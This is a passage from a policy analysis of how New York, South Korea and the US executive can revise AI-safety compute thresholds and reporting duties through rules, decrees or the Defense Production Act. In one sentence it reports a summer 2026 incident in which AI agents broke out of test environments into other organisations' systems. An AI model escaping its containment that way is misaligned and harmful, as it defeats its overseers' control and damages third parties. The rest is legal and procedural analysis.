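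The registration statement may be the easiest place to ask developers for more information. Large developers must file one before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it at least every two years. The statute requires company names, addresses, owners and contacts, and "all the information required by the office". DIGIT could arguably add a routine question just by changing the form, but a formal rule would be safer for a question about, say, each model's training compute.

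The office has to ask the legislature for everything else. From 1 January 2028 it must report each year on safety incidents and recommend any updates to the law, so the compute threshold may first come up for formal review then.

### New York's rulemaking steps

The rulemaking clause in S. 8828 takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. Many New York statutes let agencies adopt rules before a law takes effect, but S. 8828 has no such provision. The office can draft rules before that date but probably cannot adopt them.

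The State Administrative Procedure Act sets the ordinary steps. The office sends the Secretary of State its proposed text, along with statements on costs, small businesses and jobs. About two weeks later, a notice of the proposal appears in the State Register, which comes out every Wednesday. The public then has at least 60 days to comment. If the office makes substantial changes, it must publish the revised version and accept comments for another 45 days. Once it adopts the rule, it publishes an assessment of the comments, and the rule normally takes effect when the notice of adoption appears in the State Register.

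If the first proposal appeared on 6 January 2027, the comment period would run until 7 March and the rule could be in force around 24 March. One round of revisions would delay that to about the end of May. The Department of Financial Services has taken longer over contested rules. It proposed a major amendment to its cybersecurity regulation in November 2022 and adopted it a year later.

The office can also use an emergency procedure, which the European Commission lacks for delegated acts under the AI Act. To use it, the office must find that immediate adoption is necessary for public health, safety or general welfare, and that waiting for comments would be against the public interest. The rule takes effect on the day the office files it and lasts for up to 90 days. The office can readopt it for 60 days at a time while it completes the ordinary steps. After an incident like those of summer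 2026, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, the office could plausibly use this procedure to demand follow-up information from every large developer at once.

A joint commission of both houses of New York's legislature reviews state regulations and can object to them, but the legislature can cancel one only by passing a new law. A company normally has four months to challenge a regulation in court.

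No proposed rule under the RAISE Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. The state's new AI oversight office was still getting started. It gained its first full-time employee, a deputy director, on 21 September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened registration on 10 November. A spokesperson would not specify what enforcement action companies might face for failing to register (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week after registration opened, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

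Hochul has bigger changes in mind, and said in September that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. In late November, Wilson (2026) reported in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* that Hochul would make AI regulation a main theme of her January address to the legislature. A duty to build a kill switch would take a new law, because it is not a reporting or publication requirement and the office could hardly create it under section 1429.

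### South Korea's threshold by decree

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to AI systems whose training compute exceeds a level "prescribed by Presidential Decree". Companies that operate these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up arrangements for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The National Assembly set the duties and chose compute as the measure, but left the threshold to the executive.

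South Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations. The ministry calls systems at or above it "high-performance AI", according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The ministry said it had considered technical progress and foreign rules, including the American figure of 10^26.

Baker Botts, a law firm that reviewed the ministry's drafts, describes a further layer of rules below the decree, a "Safety Assurance Notice" that adds risk-based criteria to the compute threshold. The minister issues such notices without the cabinet or the president, normally after at least 20 days of public notice, so part of the test for who is covered can change faster than the threshold itself.

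The Act also defines a separate category, "high-impact" AI, by fields of use such as public services and student assessment. In the English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a presidential decree may add other areas if they significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. A court could apply that limit, but Article 32 has no equivalent guidance on how high or low the compute figure should be.

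#### How the ministry wrote the decree

The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, a year before it was due to take effect. The ministry showed a draft decree to the national AI strategy committee nearly eight months later, on 8 September. The ministry planned to open the formal comment period in October and finish by the end of the year, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

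Both dates slipped. The formal comment period ran for 40 days, from 12 November to 22 December (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). On 24 December the ministry announced that it would keep the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). That left only two days to consider the comments, although the draft had been circulating since September and some organisations had already responded to it. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*), and it took effect with the Act the next day.

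The whole process took 136 days from the first draft and 71 days from the start of the formal comment period.

#### How the government would amend it

Changing the figure requires another presidential decree. The ministry drafts the amendment, consults other ministries, and publishes it for comment, normally for at least 40 days. If the amendment creates or strengthens a burden on companies, a government committee on regulation must review it. The Ministry of Government Legislation checks the wording and legal basis. The cabinet then deliberates, the president signs, and the prime minister and responsible ministers countersign. A decree that imposes duties should normally take effect at least 30 days after promulgation.

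These steps make it slightly easier to loosen the rule than to tighten it. The ministry can skip the regulatory review and the 30-day wait when it raises the threshold, because that releases companies from a duty, but it must complete both to lower the threshold.

The government can speed up most of this process in an emergency. It can shorten or skip the comment period for urgent or unforeseeable reasons, request a faster regulatory review, and waive the 30-day wait. The original decree took effect one day after the president signed it, so the wait is flexible, though companies had known the starting date for a year.

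The National Assembly receives each decree after the government issues it. Members can declare that a decree goes beyond the Act and ask the government to respond, but they cannot annul it without passing a law. Courts can refuse to apply a decree they find unlawful.

No amendment to the compute figure appears to have become public by early December 2026, but legislators have been more active than the ministry. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, an article for a Korean news site, 안 (2026) counted nine bills to amend the Act introduced between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage individual models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. That would give South Korea a power similar to the European Commission's power to designate a single model, which no compute threshold can replace.

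In November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before it writes new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

### Halving the threshold

Suppose each government wants to lower its threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, so that a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations meets it. The last column of the table shows what New York's office could do with its existing power.

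| | New York: halve the threshold | South Korea: halve the threshold | New York: require an extra report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | A new law | A presidential decree | A rule of the office |
| Who signs | The governor | The president, with countersignatures from the prime minister and ministers | The office, which answers to the superintendent of financial services |
| Who must be consulted | Nobody outside the legislature | Other ministries, the public, the regulatory review committee and the cabinet | The public |
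| Who can block it | Either house, or the governor by veto unless two-thirds of both houses override it | The president; courts afterwards | Courts afterwards |
| Shortest ordinary time | Three legislative days | About eleven and a half weeks from publication | About eleven weeks from publication |
| Shortest time in an emergency | One day | Days to a few weeks | The day of filing |

Legislation in New York is the fastest ordinary route on paper. The state constitution requires a bill to be on members' desks in its final form for three legislative days before a vote, and the governor can waive that wait by certifying that an immediate vote is necessary. In practice a bill can take longer, because it needs majorities in both houses and legislators have to make time for it. Hochul and the legislature had settled the terms of the RAISE amendments by 19 December 2025, but the amendments still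 took 14 weeks to become law.

South Korea's decree has a longer minimum legal timeline but needs no vote in the Assembly. If the ministry published a draft on 7 December 2026, comments would close on 16 January. The cabinet could approve the decree on 19 January, and if the government promulgated it a week later, the new threshold would apply from 25 February. This schedule would require the regulatory review to run alongside the comment period. The minister might also have to adjust the notice, since a model above the new threshold could still fall outside the risk-based criteria.

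### Objections and replies

Companies object most to the uncertainty. For a year, companies in South Korea had the text of the Act but could not tell exactly whom it covered. An article for the privacy association IAPP says the Act gives "scant detail" on the scope of the duties, and that companies had to wait for the decree and guidelines. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, asked the ministry to define key terms more precisely and raised concerns about procedure. The finished decree still left some confusion. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* criticised the new term "high-performance" AI because a system could be both high-performance and high-impact, and therefore face two sets of requirements.

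In reply, the ministry refused to suspend the duties, but it pledged to apply them flexibly and to hold off on fines for a time. An official defended the safety rules as resting on "the most basic level of global consensus", according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. This defense has some merit, since a Korean threshold that matches California's and New York's gives an international developer only one threshold to track. The match also weakens the case for a separate power to change the Korean threshold, because changing it would end the match.

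New York responded to the same worry differently. Hochul had complained that the 2025 bill was too vague, and the amended law sets both coverage thresholds in the statute but lets the office expand reporting. A developer can therefore work out whether it is covered, but not what it will have to disclose in two years. Tech:NYC (2026), which represents technology companies in New York, welcomed the plan for DIGIT in January as a "clear, consistent framework", but it was commenting on the idea of a single office, before the legislature had adopted section 1429. A White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. Extra reporting rules from DIGIT would add to the differences between states.

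The democratic objection is stronger in South Korea. The constitution lets the Assembly delegate matters to a presidential decree only if the law specifically defines the scope of the delegation, and Article 32 of the AI law gives no range for the compute figure. The president could set it at 10^24 and cover many more companies, or at 10^28 and cover almost none. The government's best answer is that the figure is technical and will need frequent changes, and the Constitutional Court has accepted looser delegation for such matters. The Assembly also kept the power to choose the duties.

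South Korean critics worried at least as much that the executive would do too little. When the draft decree came out in November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies said it would hurt their competitiveness. The ministry that drafts the decree is also responsible for promoting the AI industry, and it described its approach as "minimum necessary regulation". A regulator in that position can weaken a law without amending it, by setting a high threshold and leaving it there or by being lenient with fines.

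Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the AI strategy committee, said in November 2026 that the government wanted AI legislation that companies could predict and the public could trust (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*). Lenient enforcement does little to make the law predictable, because a company that relies on it still has to guess when the fines will start.

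## The Defense Production Act and the 2023 US reporting duties

New York's oversight office and South Korea's president can adjust AI rules that their legislatures wrote. The US had no comparable federal law in 2023. President Biden instead ordered AI developers to report under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to secure military supplies. His order set the reporting thresholds and let the Commerce Secretary revise them, neither of which required a vote in Congress.

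### What section 705 lets the president demand

Most of the Act concerns supply. Title I lets the president put government contracts ahead of a company's other orders, and Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies for companies that expand production. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain from any person any information that may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*).

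The president can make such demands "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials can require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its books and premises, and question people under oath. The word "otherwise" allows methods as informal as a questionnaire with a deadline. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers industry studies, which assess whether US industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out many of these studies by sending companies mandatory surveys.

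Section 705 sets two conditions. A competent official must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition was easy to meet for the largest AI models in 2023.

Anyone who wilfully ignores a demand faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992. General federal sentencing law allows a fine of up to $200,000 for an organisation, which is still trivial for a frontier developer. A court order is a more serious threat. Section 706 lets the president ask a judge to order compliance, and a company that defies the order risks contempt penalties that can grow daily.

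If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish what it sends unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. Section 705 can therefore be used to inform the government, but it could not easily support public disclosure rules like California's.

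### How Executive Order 14110 used the power

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

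Model developers had to describe their current and planned training, how they protected it against intruders, who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government issued testing guidance, these included any results on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to develop, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The order did not require developers to run these tests, so those that did little testing had few results to report.

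#### The thresholds and who could change them

The order's thresholds were interim. The Secretary of Commerce had to define the technical conditions for coverage, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then update them "as needed on a regular basis". The draft rule that BIS published in September 2024 was the first attempt to set those conditions.

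| What the threshold covered | Interim threshold, October 2023 | Draft rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | No separate threshold |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with networking above 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 300 gigabits per second |

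This updating power was broader than any that the EU, New York or California has created for its threshold. The Secretary could change the "technical conditions", a phrase broad enough to allow replacing compute with another measure, and the order did not limit how far the threshold could move or in which direction. The order fixed what companies had to report, but the president could change that by amending it.

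The lower biological threshold reflected a worry that a specialised model could be dangerous at a much smaller size. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, roughly ten times the interim biological threshold but only a hundredth of the general one. The draft rule would have dropped the lower threshold, although the Secretary could have restored it later.

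The cluster test looked precise but left out how to count. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training at the time, can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the number of chips needed to reach the threshold is

10^20 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500

and at 16 bits it is about 101,000. The company xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 2024, so it was well above the threshold on one count and about one per cent below it on the other. Chip makers also advertise speeds that assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the headline figure. The draft excluded sparsity, which settled part of the problem.

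### From the order to the revocation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 28 January 2024 | The 90-day deadline for requiring reports expires |
| 29 January 2024 | The White House announces that Commerce has used the Act to compel reports from developers |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes its draft rule on quarterly reporting |
| 11 October 2024 | The comment period closes |
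| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order on his first day in office |

Commerce met the deadline because it sent companies a survey instead of writing a regulation. BIS later described the survey as a pilot. The survey could bind the companies that received it, but any other company that crossed a threshold would have had to work out its duties from an executive order addressed to the Secretary of Commerce. The draft rule was meant to turn the survey into a standing duty for every covered company.

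#### What the draft rule would have required

The draft would have required any US company or individual to notify BIS each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the second threshold, that it had under way or planned within the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. For the seven quarters after notifying BIS, the company would have had to report changes or confirm that it had nothing to report.

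A developer that decided in May 2025 to begin a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in October would have told BIS in its July notification, because the run was due to start within six months. It would have answered BIS's questions in August, before training started. SB 53 does not require most disclosures until deployment.

The questions could have covered the order's three topics, which were training activities, ownership and protection of weights, and red-team results. The draft added a fourth, other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. Within these topics, BIS could have changed its questions every quarter without amending the rule. If developers had begun to train models mainly by letting them practise on computer tasks, BIS could have asked about it in the next round. By contrast, the European Commission would need a delegated act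 to add a standing question to Annex XI.

The draft would have made the thresholds harder to change, though, because it put the figures in the regulation itself, so each revision would have needed a new proposal and comment period. The draft also applied the threshold to a single "training run", whereas the order had applied it to all the computing power used to train a model. Under a literal reading of the draft, a company could have trained one model in two runs of 7 × 10^25 operations each without falling under the rule. A court might have treated the two runs as one, but BIS should have closed the gap in the text.

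BIS estimated that the rule would cover no more than 15 companies. The agency asked for comments on the thresholds, the quarterly schedule, and how to collect and store such sensitive material. It did not publish a final rule in the 101 days between the end of the comment period and the revocation.

#### What companies are known to have reported

The government does not appear to have released the list of companies that received the first survey or any of their answers, and section 705's confidentiality rule gave it good reason not to. So little is public that it is impossible to say whether the reports changed any decision inside government.

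Public facts suggest that the early reports were mostly about plans, security and computing clusters. No general-purpose model released before the revocation had clearly exceeded 10^26 operations, so for most developers the duty to report test results would have begun to matter only in 2025. The test results that the government published in this period came from separate, voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models, and the institute published evaluations of two of them that autumn and winter.

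### The Act's own rulemaking procedure

US agencies normally make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Section 709 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), codified in the U.S. Code as *Public participation in rulemaking*, exempts DPA regulations from the APA's rulemaking and hearing provisions. It instead requires the government to publish a regulation in the Federal Register, accept comments for at least 30 days, and respond to them in writing when it issues the final version.

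Section 709 saves a modest amount of time. It removes the 30-day wait that ordinary law imposes on most rules between publication and taking effect. Ordinary law sets no minimum comment period, though agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. BIS gave the public the Act's minimum of 30 days to comment in 2024, so the Act would have allowed a final rule before the end of October if BIS had been able to read and answer the comments that quickly.

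An official can also waive the comment period before issuing a rule if "urgent and compelling circumstances" make it impracticable. The rule must then be temporary, the official must publish the reasons with it, and the public must have at least 30 days to comment before any version becomes final. Section 709 does not say how long "temporary" may last. Commerce could have tried this in January 2024 for all developers at once. It might have struggled to explain the urgency, because the order itself had allowed 90 days. (BIS often issues export-control rules without prior comment, but under a different law.)

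Section 709 covers only regulations, so a survey needs no comment period under the Defense Production Act. The Paperwork Reduction Act usually requires the White House budget office to approve a set of questions sent to ten or more people or companies. BIS already had standing approval for its industrial surveys, which makes this step much shorter.

The exemption also leaves in place judicial review under a separate chapter of administrative law, which lets judges strike down an agency's action as arbitrary or beyond its powers. A company could have challenged the final rule in court, and BIS would have had to show that it had considered the objections.

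### Can a defence-supply law cover AI safety reports?

No company is known to have challenged the 2024 demands in court, so it is unsettled whether section 705 supports them. They may not fit the Act's purpose. Industry studies assess "the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense", which most naturally means whether factories can make enough of something. But a test of whether a chatbot helps amateurs grow a pathogen measures a danger to the public. Critics of the order thought Biden was using a procurement law to regulate a consumer technology because Congress had not given him an AI law.

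BIS replied in the draft rule that the two subjects were connected. It argued that makers of military equipment already used such models, and that the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and whether foreign spies could steal or sabotage them. The Act's definitions support this argument, because "national defense" includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose failure would damage national security, the economy, or public health. A model that can find flaws in a power grid's software is clearly relevant to protecting such infrastructure.

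The reply works better for some questions than for others. Who holds the weights, how well a company guards them, and how much computing power the country has are ordinary questions for an industrial survey. Asking for results on hacking and biological weapons is defensible because they concern threats to infrastructure and public health. A question about whether a model gives biased mortgage advice would have little to do with defence, and a company could reasonably refuse to answer it.

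Bloomberg News reported in 2011 that Commerce had used the Act to make telecommunications companies list the foreign-made equipment and software in their networks and describe security incidents. That survey is a precedent for asking about security, and it resembles the AI reports much more closely than a count of machine tools would. But it also went unchallenged, so it shows only how officials read the law.

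A second objection is that section 705 does not authorize recurring reports. It refers to an "investigation, inspection, or inquiry" whose scope officials define beforehand, and a "study" also sounds like something that ends, so a quarterly duty with no end date looks more like regulation. But the same section lets the president "require such reports and the keeping of such records", by regulation if he chooses, and it would be odd to make companies keep records for an inquiry that could happen only once. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress provided specifically for a yearly report on "offsets", the side deals that foreign governments demand when they buy American weapons, and exporters supply the data every year. This could suggest that Congress says so explicitly when it wants recurring reports, or that recurring reports are consistent with the Act. The first reading is slightly stronger, but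 probably not strong enough to overcome the express words about reports and records.

The objection with the widest political support is that presidents of both parties have used the Act too broadly. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Act a general-purpose tool of intervention that rests on "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". He is criticising subsidies for favoured industries. A demand for information costs taxpayers and companies far less, but it depends on the same definition, and each broad use makes the next one easier to defend.

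### How courts would decide

Courts have long given officials wide latitude to demand information. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring companies to report on their compliance with an earlier ruling. It said such a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. A developer challenging a section 705 survey would therefore focus on whether the agency had the authority to conduct it. Several recent decisions affect how judges would assess that question.

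#### Loper Bright

For forty years, a court that found a statute ambiguous accepted the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as Chevron deference, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo in June 2024, and judges must now find the best reading themselves. BIS published its draft less than three months after the ruling, so it could not have counted on a court to accept its view of what an industry study may include.

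But Loper Bright also recognises that Congress sometimes gives an official discretion, often by using a word such as "appropriate". The court then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the official acted reasonably within them. Section 705 contains both "appropriate" and "in his discretion". Judges would decide for themselves whether a study of the industrial base can include red-team results, but if they said yes, they would probably let BIS choose the compute threshold and the questions. Later changes to the threshold would therefore be safer from legal challenge than the original decision to regulate.

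#### Major questions and the tariff case

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Judges are especially suspicious when an agency finds a sweeping new power in an old statute. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in West Virginia v. EPA in 2022, holding that an old provision of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country's electricity supply from coal to cleaner sources.

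A company could argue that this describes the 2023 order exactly. The statute was 73 years old, nobody had used it on AI models before, and Congress was debating its own AI bills. The government's best answer is that the burden was small. The draft would have required perhaps 15 companies to answer questions, and it banned nothing and set no safety standard. The Act also explicitly mentions reports, whereas the EPA relied on the vague phrase "best system of emission reduction".

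That answer would have been weaker if the Commerce Secretary had tightened the rules, for example by lowering the general threshold to 10^23 operations or using the reports to decide which models companies could release. The claimed power would then have looked much larger. The doctrine therefore limits how far an official can use a general statute to update rules, even if the statute itself contains no such limit.

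In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on another old, broadly worded statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Act lets the president "regulate" imports during a national emergency, and Trump had used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. The Court held by six votes to three, in Learning Resources v. Trump, that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied partly on the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary.

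So no majority supported applying the doctrine to security statutes, but six justices read one of them strictly against the president. An administration that revived AI reporting could not expect judges to be less strict merely because it invoked national defence. It would still have a stronger case than the administration that lost on tariffs, because section 705 lets the president require reports from any person, whereas the 1977 law does not mention tariffs or duties.

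#### Nondelegation

A company might also challenge section 705 itself. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may let others make rules only if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only in 1935. In FCC v. Consumers' Research, in June 2025, it declined by six votes to three to make the test stricter. The case concerned payments that telephone companies must make to subsidise service in poor and rural areas. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress had stated its policy and set adequate boundaries, and that it did not need to cap the amount.

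Section 705 should easily pass the nondelegation test, because the information must help to administer the Act or to assess industry's ability to support the national defence, and officials must define each inquiry in advance. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, added that the doctrine has even less force in national security and foreign policy. The three dissenting justices would have enforced stricter limits, and a future Court could move closer to their view. For now, a court is much more likely to reject an open-ended power to set a compute threshold because it exceeds the statute than because it violates the nondelegation doctrine.

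A survey limited to computing capacity, security and dangerous capabilities would probably survive a legal challenge. A permanent rule requiring quarterly reports would be harder to defend, though the government would still have the stronger argument. An order to run particular tests or publish the answers would need a different law.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no executive order appears to have revived mandatory AI reporting under the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has continued to test models under voluntary agreements.

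Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the instruction to collect AI reports but left the underlying power in place. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegates the Act's powers to federal agencies and does not depend on Biden's order, so Commerce could in principle send another survey to AI developers without a new order from the president. Commerce still surveys other industries. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what was holding back 3D printing in the defence industry.

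An administration that wanted AI reports could therefore send companies questions within weeks, but the next president could stop collecting the reports as quickly as Trump did.

#### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The Act came up again in AI policy in February 2026, in a dispute unrelated to reporting. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the 27th to accept every lawful use. The Pentagon threatened that if Anthropic refused, it would either use the Act to compel the company or designate it a supply-chain risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

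The threat rested on Title I, which plainly lets the government have its orders filled first for a product that a company sells. It is doubtful that Title I also lets the government demand a version of Claude without its usual restrictions. Commerce's regulations allow a company to reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that such a version was one. Instead, the Pentagon chose the supply-chain designation, which rests on procurement laws, so the courts never had to decide the question.

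Section 705 had no known role in the dispute. But companies that saw officials threaten a developer with one part of the Act may be less willing to cooperate with a survey under another part, and more likely to test its limits in court.

#### An Act that Congress keeps renewing at the last minute

Most of the Defense Production Act, including the power behind the 2023 reports, expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent sections, which do not include sections 705 and 709.

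Congress let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025 and revived it in November, with a new expiry date of 30 January 2026. In December it moved the date to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The next extension was a single sentence in a temporary spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of 2 August, already contained that sentence. The text that the House took up on 1 September replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the bill the next day (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

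In early December 2026, section 705 was therefore still in force but would expire within days unless Congress extended it again. No further extension appears to have become law by then. The DPA Modernization Act would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031, and a House committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April. The Senate had no matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed extending the DPA to the same date through another bill.

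The modernization bill would also let the president use the Title I power over contracts only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That would make a threat like Hegseth's harder to carry out. The Congressional Research Service lists the bill's main changes, and none concerns reporting by AI developers, so renewal on these terms would not change the argument over section 705.

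If the Act lapsed, it would be unclear whether the president kept the section 705 powers. Section 705 grants them while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but section 717, which ends most of the Act on a fixed date, doesn't exempt section 705. The government could argue that the two extra years would be meaningless if the powers expired with the rest of the Act. A company could answer that Congress listed the sections that survive and left this one out. The government's argument is stronger for an inquiry into past conduct, such as whether a supplier obeyed an earlier order, than for a new AI survey, because the survey would have to help administer an Act that had mostly stopped operating.

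Existing duties would be uncertain too. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority contracts but could arguably place orders under old ones, because the Act protects contracts and other obligations that predate its expiry. A quarterly reporting duty doesn't fit that protection well, since a company doesn't agree to it as it would to a contract. Section 706 preserves the government's right to sue over violations that predate a lapse, so in October 2025 the government could still have sued a developer that had failed to file a report due in September. A developer that missed a report due during the lapse would have had a good defence.

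## How long the routes take in practice

The US Commerce Department took about three months to turn President Biden's executive order into questions for AI developers. The European Commission has had the power to change its compute threshold since August 2024 and has not used it. To compare routes like these, it helps to separate three intervals:

- from the time officials recognise a need to the time they publish a formal proposal
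- from the proposal to legal force
- from legal force to the first disclosure that a regulator or the public receives

Legal time limits mostly apply to the second interval, but the longest delays often come in the first. No government appears to have used an updating power to change an AI compute threshold already in force, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

### Delegated acts in other fields

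The EU's Digital Services Act entitles researchers to data from the largest online platforms, but the Commission first had to adopt a delegated act setting the technical conditions. The Digital Services Act entered into force on 16 November 2022. The Commission published a draft of the delegated act 713 days later, on 29 October 2024, and adopted the final version on 1 July 2025. The rules took effect on 29 October 2025, 365 days after the draft was published. Parliament and the Council had three months to object, which was less than a tenth of the total time.

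After the draft appeared, the Commission's own work took most of the time. Public comments closed on 10 December 2024, after six weeks, and the Commission then spent almost seven months revising the draft and approving it internally. Researchers had to wait even longer for data, because they must apply to a national regulator, which has up to 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a request.

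The Commission moved much faster when it only had to update monetary thresholds. EU accounting law sorts companies by balance sheet, turnover and staff, and requires larger ones to disclose more. The Commission must review the monetary thresholds at least every five years to account for inflation. In 2023 it raised them by about 25%, which took the turnover threshold for a large company from €40 million to €50 million. It published the draft on 13 September and adopted the act on 17 October. The act entered into force on 24 December, 102 days after the draft was published.

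That change was easy to justify because its size could be based on official inflation figures, and easy to pass because it released companies from duties. But the old thresholds dated from 2013, so the need for an update had been growing for ten years. Member states then had until 24 December 2024 to put it into national law.

Even an act that nobody contests can take over three months. *2024 update of the taxonomy for the single electronic reporting format*, an entry in the EU procedures database Parltrack, covers a technical change to the format of company reports. The Commission published the act on 26 September 2024, and the database lists it as having no objections from Parliament on 11 January 2025, 107 days later.

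A veto can add more than a year. On 13 February 2019 the Commission adopted a list of 23 countries and territories with weak controls on money laundering, including Saudi Arabia and four US territories. The Council rejected it unanimously on 7 March, complaining that the Commission had not drawn it up transparently. The Commission changed its method and in May 2020 adopted a new list without Saudi Arabia or the US territories. It entered into force on 9 July 2020, 490 days after the veto. Parliament and the Council have blocked only a handful of the hundreds of delegated acts the Commission has adopted, but the Commission has reason to avoid proposing acts it expects them to reject.

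### Rulemaking in the United States

US agencies' timelines are better documented. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average. The quickest took about a year and the slowest nearly 14. In a 2012 study of workplace safety standards, the GAO found that they took more than seven years on average. Both averages include the work an agency does before it publishes a draft.

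These rules may be slower than most, because the GAO studied significant ones. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) studied four decades of Interior Department rules and found only weak evidence that procedure had seriously slowed the department down. Agencies can also issue rules without first publishing a proposal, as the GAO found they did for about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010.

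An agency can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes public comments. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion this way on 13 January 2025. The rule gave different groups of countries different access to advanced AI chips and required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It took effect the same day, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

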